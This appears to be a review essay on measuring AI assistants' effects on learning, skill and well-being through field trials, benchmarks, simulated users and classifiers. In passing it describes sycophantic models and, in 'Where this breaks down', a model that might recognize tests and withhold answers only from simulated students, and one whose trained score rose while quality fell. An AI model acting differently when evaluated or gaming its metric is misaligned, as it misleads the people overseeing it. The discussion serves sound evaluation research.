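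Li and colleagues also had problems, mostly with missing data. Their trial covered 67 class-terms (one class in one term), but the analysis of exam scores includes only 44. Most of the exclusions followed the published plan, for instance when a new instructor took over. The researchers dropped ten others under a rule they hadn't preregistered, because students in those classes could have used AI in the exam.

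The exclusion rule is sensible, since those exams might have measured assisted performance. But unplanned exclusions always leave some doubt, because researchers could have chosen a different rule. Instructors did choose their exams as the outcome before they knew which group they were in, which is somewhat reassuring.

A subtler problem was that the researchers could get individual scores for everyone in the comparison classes, but in the classes with AI tools they got them only for students who agreed to share them. If weaker students agree less often, the classes with AI will look better than they are. The safer figure is the gain in class averages, 0.26 SD (0.02 to 0.51), because those averages include all students.

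Li and colleagues present their result as contradicting the Maryland trial. The tools did differ, since most instructors in Li's study made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. But the Maryland estimate is so uncertain that the two results may hardly conflict.

Ratings again did not track learning. This time the tools improved learning, but course evaluations showed no detectable change (−0.11 SD, interval −0.31 to 0.10), so a university that judged the tools by those evaluations would have seen no reason to keep using them.

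### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

The students in Maryland wouldn't use the assistant. METR had the opposite problem in a trial it began in August 2025. Its first trial had found that AI slowed experienced developers down. The new one had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. As before, developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Many now worked with agents such as Claude Code, which can complete a whole task on their own.

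| | Developers | Change in time per job when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take the returning developers 82 minutes with it and the new ones 96. The uncertainty intervals for both estimates include no effect. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the people and jobs that would have shown the largest savings were missing from the trial.

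A growing share of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

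Suppose a developer has ten jobs, each of which takes 100 minutes by hand. With AI, six of them take 95 minutes and four take 20, a saving of 35% across all ten. If the developer keeps the four jobs where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%. Because of random assignment, that figure is still accurate for the six remaining jobs, but it understates how much time AI saves across all the developer's work.

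Unfinished jobs probably also make AI look less useful than it is. Some developers were less likely to finish a job when they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those jobs. If developers abandon the longest jobs, the measured average time without AI is too short.

The argument about withheld jobs assumes that developers know where AI saves them time. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the developers in it believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If people held back jobs for which AI only seemed faster, the estimate would be less biased, or might even be biased in the other direction. But it's hard for developers to be wrong about a very large saving, such as when a job would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

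Agents also made time harder to measure. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some had trouble saying how long each job had taken. A developer who counts only the minutes spent typing will make AI look faster than one who also counts the time spent waiting for the agent. METR concludes that its data are only very weak evidence about how much AI's benefit has grown.

Refusals are especially worrying in a trial that looks for harm, because they could hide it. Suppose a company asks programmers who have used AI for two years to work without it for two weeks, to see whether they have lost skill. Those who have lost the most have the best reason to say no. The volunteers would be the people who can still manage alone, and the company would wrongly conclude that its staff had kept their skills.

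METR has considered several changes, each with a drawback. If it paid developers more for a shorter experiment, fewer would probably refuse to join, but a short experiment can't detect a slow decline. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But it would make people even less willing to join, and the trial would need more developers for the same precision.

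### When everyone in the trial has AI

METR's November 2026 pilot compared people using Claude Fable 5 with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. It avoided the refusals because everyone could use AI. Participants also couldn't hold back tasks, because METR chose the task.

This design measures progress between models well but, like any trial that only compares two versions, can't show what either one does to people compared with having no AI. If $Y$ is a person's average result with the new model, the old one or none, the trial measures

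$$Y_{new} - Y_{old} = (Y_{new} - Y_{none}) - (Y_{old} - Y_{none})$$

A trial that compares two models can't detect any harm they share. Suppose programmers take a debugging test without AI after a year of work. Those who had no assistant score 70, those who had the old model score 60, and those who had the new one score 62. The trial would correctly show that the new model leaves people 2 points better at debugging than the old one, but it would miss that they are 8 points worse than if they'd had no assistant.

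In principle, researchers could add the result to that of an older trial that compared the old model with no AI, but only if both trials had similar people doing similar work. METR's earlier trials don't qualify, because the developers in them chose their own tasks on projects they already knew.

Even a group that agrees to work without AI today may no longer be the right comparison. Suppose a job took a programmer 100 minutes by hand in 2024 and takes 80 minutes with AI now. If the programmer's skills have faded, the same job might take 120 minutes by hand. In a new trial, AI would appear to save 33% of the time, but the saving compared with 2024 is only 20%. The rest of the apparent saving comes from the programmer's lost skill.

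The best remaining control groups are people who haven't started using AI for the skill in question, such as younger pupils or trainees in their first week. Even they may not stay in the control group for long. In Li and colleagues' trial, every instructor in the comparison group introduced AI the next term, which left no comparison group for measuring effects over two years.

### Other ways to get a wrong answer

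Many people in control groups already use a chatbot, which shrinks the effect a trial can measure. Suppose that using any chatbot lowers a student's score by 0.20 SD, and that 95% of students offered one use one, but so do 75% of students in the control group. The offer raises chatbot use by only 20 percentage points, so the trial will measure a loss of 20% of 0.20, or 0.04 SD. Detecting that loss would take 25 times as many students as it would if everyone offered a chatbot used one and nobody in the control group did. A null result from such a trial may correctly reflect the effect of offering one more chatbot, but it isn't evidence that chatbots are harmless.

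Effects can also spread between groups. A Maryland student might have had the chatbot in one course but not in four others. If having it changed how that student worked in all five, grades in the control group would also have changed, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect. Randomizing whole universities would prevent this, but few researchers could recruit enough of them.

People who leave a trial can undo the balance that random assignment created. EDUCAUSE's conference program *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* lists over 40 instructors and 3,000 students for the Maryland study, whereas the paper reports 30 and 2,379. The larger figures may be planned or rounded numbers. But if ten instructors had left after learning which group they were in, the remaining two groups might not have been comparable even at the start.

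Novelty can make a tool look better or worse than it is. People may use a new tool eagerly for a month and then forget it, or use it badly until they learn how. Instructors may also put extra effort into a course they have just redesigned. Li and colleagues observed few classes in their second or third term with AI, so they can't tell whether the gain lasts.

Measuring many outcomes makes false alarms likely. If an assistant has no effect on anything and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one significant result. The Maryland finding about students whose parents hadn't gone to college could be a false alarm of this kind, because the researchers found little evidence of differences between other groups of students. The gap appeared both in the same-course sections and across all courses, but the full sample includes those sections, so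 the two results aren't independent.

Finally, the model may be retired before anyone reads the results. The Maryland students used a GPT-4o chatbot in the fall of 2025, and the working paper came out in October 2026, months after the date OpenAI set for retiring that model from ChatGPT. Paskov and colleagues rate nine problems in running such trials by how specific they are to language models, and they give the highest rating only to the difficulty of keeping the assistant the same throughout a study. Researchers can sometimes fix this by freezing one version, but a frozen version becomes outdated sooner.

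Findings about people's behavior may stay accurate longer than findings about the quality of a model's answers. In Maryland, 73.8% of requests to the chatbot asked for information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. A newer model would answer those requests better, but that alone might not change what students ask for or persuade the other 85% of students to open the chatbot.

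## Whether better offline tests could replace field trials

Developers have usually replaced an assistant by the time a year-long trial of it ends. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) cite this problem in *StudentBench* to explain why they measured what people had learned after an hour of tutoring, not what they remembered months later. Offline tests avoid the problem because a developer can run one overnight on every new version. The developer can also repeat the test exactly, compare fifty versions instead of two, and find dangerous versions before anyone uses them.

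Supporters of offline testing can also argue that benchmarks miss many harms only because nobody has written a benchmark for them.

### Harms that nobody tested for

That argument fits two of the best-known cases. The offline tests used to decide whether to launch the April 2025 GPT-4o update did not track sycophancy. In Turkey, even a crude test before the trial would have shown that the plain chatbot handed over an answer when asked "What is the answer?"

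Studies that ran an offline test and also measured people are more informative. Northcutt and colleagues ran an online randomized experiment in which 2,383 people practiced for the GRE, an American graduate admission test. Participants spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and then took a test alone. For the offline test, 51 expert tutors compared the AI tutors' lesson plans. *ChatBench* (2025) compared models' scores on benchmark questions with the scores of people who used those models.

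| Task | Offline result | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing medical symptoms | Models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases | People using them did so in under 34.5% |
| Discussing policies with more or less sycophantic assistants | Correct answers under pressure ranged from 9% to 82% | Opinions changed about equally often |
| Answering benchmark questions | GPT-4o beat a small model by 25 points | GPT-4o's users were ahead by only 5 points in one condition |
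| Practicing for the GRE | Experts' preferences clearly separated most tutors | No detectable difference in learning between AI tutors |

In all four cases, the offline result poorly predicted the size of the effect on people, usually because it exaggerated the differences between assistants. But the medical study was the only one in which systems with excellent scores left people worse at something than a control group. The evidence suggests that offline tests can detect a behavior but are bad at measuring how much it affects people.

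The GRE experiment also shows that a trial can miss small differences. Each tutor taught about 160 sessions, so a comparison of two tutors could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 5 percentage points or more. The benefit of AI tutoring over no tutoring was itself only 6.2 points. Better lesson plans may well lead to somewhat more learning, but this experiment would not have detected it.

### Sycophancy benchmarks

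*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark for personal advice. It collects a model's replies to thousands of real posts, and GPT-4o labels each reply for five behaviors: emotional validation, moral endorsement, hedged language, suggestions that change nothing (such as taking a deep breath), and accepting the user's framing. Across eight models, 76% of replies offered emotional validation, compared with 22% of human replies. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, and people did so in 60%.

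Three people labeled 750 examples by hand, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority at least 83% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o can recognize the behaviors, but not that they do harm. Results also depend heavily on which behavior a test measures. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic on an earlier benchmark.

Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can count ordinary kindness as sycophancy. Their benchmark scores agreement and kindness separately, over conversations in which a simulated user sends five messages. In one example, a team lead is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants a complaint that calls the delay deliberate. The assistant should acknowledge the anger but keep saying that nothing shows the delay was deliberate, unless the user produces evidence. The eight models tested tended to give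 in under pressure, or to reply coldly when told to put accuracy first.

The failure rates on this benchmark don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues built two candidate scenarios for each slot, and if only one made a particular DeepSeek model fail, they kept that one. This makes the test harder, which is useful for comparing models.

Experiments with people partly support separating the two scores. In the experiments on quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, taking the user's side made people less willing to make up, but warmth didn't. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues can't separate the effects of agreement and validation, because its neutral version also removed validating language. A kind sentence might have no effect on whether a man apologizes to his sister but still change how he feels about spending time with her. Until a trial varies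 agreement and validation separately, benchmark designers have to guess which should count as a failure.

### Does the tutor give the answer away?

Tutoring benchmarks often test for answer leakage. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a reply fails if the tutor states the answer, part of it, or a key step that the student was supposed to find. For 2 × 12, even "20 + 4" counts as leakage. The tutor can still confirm something the student has already worked out.

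*Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) notes that whether a text counts as a leak depends on what the tutor is permitted to reveal. The same text can be a leak during practice and appropriate in a worked solution that the teacher has authorized. A benchmark that ignores permission will wrongly penalize tutors for giving authorized solutions.

The link between leakage and learning is real but unreliable. It held in the Turkish trial and in most of the experiments on steering students that Contractor and Reyes reviewed. It failed in the experiments where students learned more from an immediate answer than from hints, or where people improved just by reading an AI-written cover letter, so a leakage test would have flagged some of the help that taught people most.

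### Simulated users

In a benchmark of whole conversations, the user is nearly always played by another language model. The simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested talked differently from real customers and also rated conversations differently. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations with the customer service agent, its overall scores were too high by 18% of the rating scale. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, so this problem may not disappear as models improve.

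*Lost in Simulation* compared simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Using a different model to simulate the shopper changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an offline test could miss harms that mainly affect them.

Students are especially hard to simulate because a model trained to be correct and helpful has to act like someone who half understands fractions. *StudentSim* (2026) cites work in which simulated students solved problems at different rates and made different mistakes from real ones. Teachers in another study found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) warns that simulated students who solve too many problems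 can make weak tutoring look successful. For example, if a simulated student "understands" after any hint, even a tutor that gives poor hints will look effective.

In *ChatBench*, training a simulator on real conversations brought large gains, though the best correlation with real users was still only 0.63, which leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) checks simulated students turn by turn against 2,000 real dialogues with human tutors. Using several simulators is probably the easiest improvement. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trained assistants on simulated users and then tested them with people. Some did much worse with people than their training suggested, and testing them on simulators they hadn't trained with showed the same gap.

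None of this makes it possible to simulate the harm itself. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, built a virtual class of 20 students who could take their worries to a chatbot. In all ten versions of the class, students were less self-reliant with an affirming chatbot than with none. But the program raises self-reliance by a fixed amount whenever a student confides in a friend or keeps a worry to themselves, so the result was largely built in. An earlier finding, that the affirming chatbot reduced stress, reversed when Tamai and Dan scaled down the effect of each conversation. They state that their numbers don't measure effects on people.

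### Classifiers on real conversations

Companies can have a model label past conversations instead of simulating users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes 25 classifiers for this purpose, which look for signs of problems such as loneliness and emotional dependence. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used this method to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or take over a personal decision. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, appeared to send them unchanged, and came back for the next one.

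The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Conversations with moderate or severe problems got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

These classifiers detect potential harm. A transcript seldom shows what the user did next, though a few users returned to say they regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them. It also can't show what the user would have done without Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot to write every text to a new partner might otherwise have asked a friend or sent something worse.

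*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) came closer to linking conversations with later outcomes. In two online studies, participants played the end of a board game with help from GPT-5.5, which the researchers had told the best next move. Participants then played similar positions alone. Language models labeled each message in the conversations.

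| Share of the user's messages that... | Correlation with score while assisted | Correlation with score alone afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Thought aloud about the position | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asked for the solution | +0.38 | −0.22 |

These figures come from 111 people playing Othello, and an earlier study of 139 people playing Connect Four found a similar pattern for thinking aloud. Among the assistant's own messages, naming the best move was associated with worse play afterward (−0.24) and describing the position with better play (+0.23). A company that looked only at assisted scores would have encouraged people to ask for the best move.

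But people chose how to talk to the assistant, and those who think aloud may be more interested in the game. Li and colleagues adjusted for some brief measures of skill, but that can't rule out this explanation. On average, people who'd had the assistant played alone about as well as 100 people who never had it, so the study found no overall loss. The study is useful for suggesting which behavior to randomize next. For example, an assistant could ask half its users what they are considering before it names a move.

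### A trial first, then a test for every release

The obvious way to use both methods is to let each do what it does well:

1. A trial randomizes how often an assistant shows some behavior and measures what happens to people.
2. An offline test measures that behavior in every new version, and the developer holds back versions above a limit based on the trial.
3. An occasional new trial checks that the behavior still predicts the harm.

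For skills, Trattner's proposal for testing fact-checking assistants is a good template for the first step. It randomly assigns people to four kinds of practice: with an AI that gives its verdict first, with an AI that shows evidence and asks for the person's judgment before giving its verdict, without AI, or an unrelated activity. One or two weeks later, everyone judges new claims without AI. The difference in later accuracy between two kinds of practice is what Trattner calls the epistemic transfer effect:

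$$\text{ETE}(c,k) = \mathbb{E}[\text{later accuracy after practice } c] - \mathbb{E}[\text{later accuracy after practice } k]$$

Offline tests can easily detect whether an AI gives its verdict first, so this trial would show whether that is worth testing for. The two versions of the AI would have to be the same in other respects, such as their explanations and sources. Trattner also recommends deciding beforehand what the smallest loss that matters would be.

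Here is how the whole procedure might work for a tutoring company, with invented numbers. The company randomly gives 1,600 students one of two tutors that differ only in how readily they give answers away. One does so in 10% of conversations and the other in 60%. On an exam without the tutor, students with the second one score 0.20 SD lower, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.30. If the loss grows in a straight line, it is

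$$\text{expected loss} = 0.4 \times (\text{leakage} - 0.10)$$

The company will accept a loss of at most 0.05 SD compared with the stricter tutor. By this formula, leakage can rise to 22.5%. At the unfavorable end of the interval, where the slope is 0.6, leakage can rise only to about 18%, and the company sensibly picks that limit.

| New version | Leakage in offline test | Expected loss | Decision |
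|---|---|---|---|
| March | 14% | 0.02 SD | Release |
| June | 35% | 0.10 SD | Hold back and fix |
| September | 12% | 0.01 SD | Release, with a new trial |

Suppose the September trial finds a loss of 0.15 SD instead of 0.01. The staff read some conversations and find that when students ask for an answer, the new version shows a complete solution to the same problem with different numbers. The offline test doesn't count this as leakage, but students copy the steps without learning how to solve the problem. The company adds this kind of response to the test and reruns the test on the September version.

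A trial with about 700 students per version would usually detect a loss of 0.15 SD, but detecting a loss of 0.05 SD would take thousands. Occasional trials can therefore show that the link between leakage and harm has become much weaker, but they could miss a small change. The first trial also had only two tutors, so it is a guess that the relationship is a straight line. Testing a third tutor with leakage of around 35% would help to check this.

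### Where this breaks down

A leakage test can't detect harms unrelated to leakage. If students stop asking their teacher questions because the tutor is always available, they lose something, but the tutor can still score perfectly on the test. The company has a chance of noticing such a harm only if its trials measure more than the harm it already suspects and somebody regularly looks through real conversations for new patterns.

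The users may change too. A slope measured on 15-year-olds may be wrong for adults who already know the material and want a quick reminder. Students who can't get an answer from the tutor may also get one from another chatbot, so a stricter tutor could score better on the offline test without having a better effect on students.

A model might also recognize the test. Simulated students who are unusually attentive and write unusually well are easy to tell from real ones, and a model could learn to withhold answers only from the simulated students. The company could check for this without a new trial by also measuring leakage in real conversations. If leakage is 12% with simulated students and 40% with real ones, the offline score is not a reliable guide to how the model behaves in real use.

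Training the model on the test is probably the worst mistake. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) scored lesson plans by rating how well each teaching decision suited the learner and averaging the ratings. They trained a model, Qwen3-32B, on the highest-scoring decisions. For the 30 learners whose original plans had scored worst, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. But 31 trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the new ones 3.03 out of 5, down from 4.46.

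The trained model raised its average score by repeating the highest-scoring choice, so every plan used the same kinds of activity five times in a row. The comparison is imperfect because the original plans came from a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the new ones had vaguer descriptions, which may explain part of the drop. No student used either set of plans. Still, the score rose while the quality it was supposed to measure apparently fell, and the educators' ratings hadn't been related to the score even before the training. A company that trains on its leakage score should expect that score to stop predicting learning sooner than it otherwise would, and should run its next trial earlier.

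### Randomizing people to a suspected harm

This procedure still needs trials in which some people get an assistant that researchers suspect is bad for them. Medical trials usually require real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The Turkish trial met that requirement because nobody knew in 2023 whether the chatbot would help or hurt. It also covered only a small part of one semester's mathematics. Giving a flattering chatbot to people in a mental health crisis would be wrong even if researchers were unsure of the average effect, because the worst outcome can't be undone.

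As evidence of harm builds up, it becomes harder to defend giving people the harmful version in a trial, but researchers can still test a remedy. They can compare the current assistant with one that should be safer, so nobody gets anything worse than they would have had anyway. They can also compare two designs that both seem acceptable. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes the British trial by Google DeepMind and Eedi, which took this second approach. The trial compared human tutors with a supervised AI, and some students were randomly assigned prewritten hints instead of a chat. All the students and tutors gave informed consent.

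Phased access, in which chance decides who gets the assistant first, is also easy to justify, but the comparison ends when the second group gets the assistant. A slow decline in skill might not appear by then.

A trial of a suspected harm also needs a stopping rule, written before the trial starts. The tutoring company could give a short quiz without the tutor after four weeks and end the trial if one group is clearly behind. Repeated checks produce false alarms, so the early threshold has to be strict, and a moderate harm will therefore continue until the planned end. The company should then offer extra lessons to the students who did worse.

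Consent makes some of these trials less accurate, because people who know that researchers are testing a chatbot for flattery will look out for it. One compromise is to tell people that they may get different versions, but not how the versions differ, and to explain everything afterward. In a study approved by an ethics board, Northcutt and colleagues got consent from everyone but didn't tell people which AI model was tutoring them. Trattner adds that when an assistant may have misled people, researchers shouldn't delay a necessary correction just to avoid affecting the final test.

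Some people think these worries are inconsistent, because releasing an untested assistant to everyone is also an experiment, but a badly designed one. Suppose a company has a million users, and a new version lowers well-being by 0.5 SD in one user out of ten. Releasing it to everyone harms 100,000 people, and without a comparison group the company may never find out. A trial that gives it to 10,000 people and compares them with 10,000 others harms about 1,000, and would very probably detect the average drop of 0.05 SD if the company measures well-being.

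The reply is that a release and a study have different purposes. People choose a product because they expect it to be useful, whereas a study uses them to learn something, so researchers owe them an explanation and a chance to refuse. If releasing an untested version to a million people is reckless, the company has a reason to be more careful about releases, but it still doesn't have permission to experiment on people in secret.

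The numbers are a good argument for trials of versions that a company would otherwise have released to everyone. They don't justify deliberately making an assistant worse, as some of the sycophancy experiments did with volunteers who had agreed to take part in research. When a trial compares two ordinary versions of a product and the company looks only at data it already has, a clear notice and an easy way to opt out may be enough. If it also wants exam results or asks users how lonely they are, it needs their explicit consent, and those who agree may not be typical.
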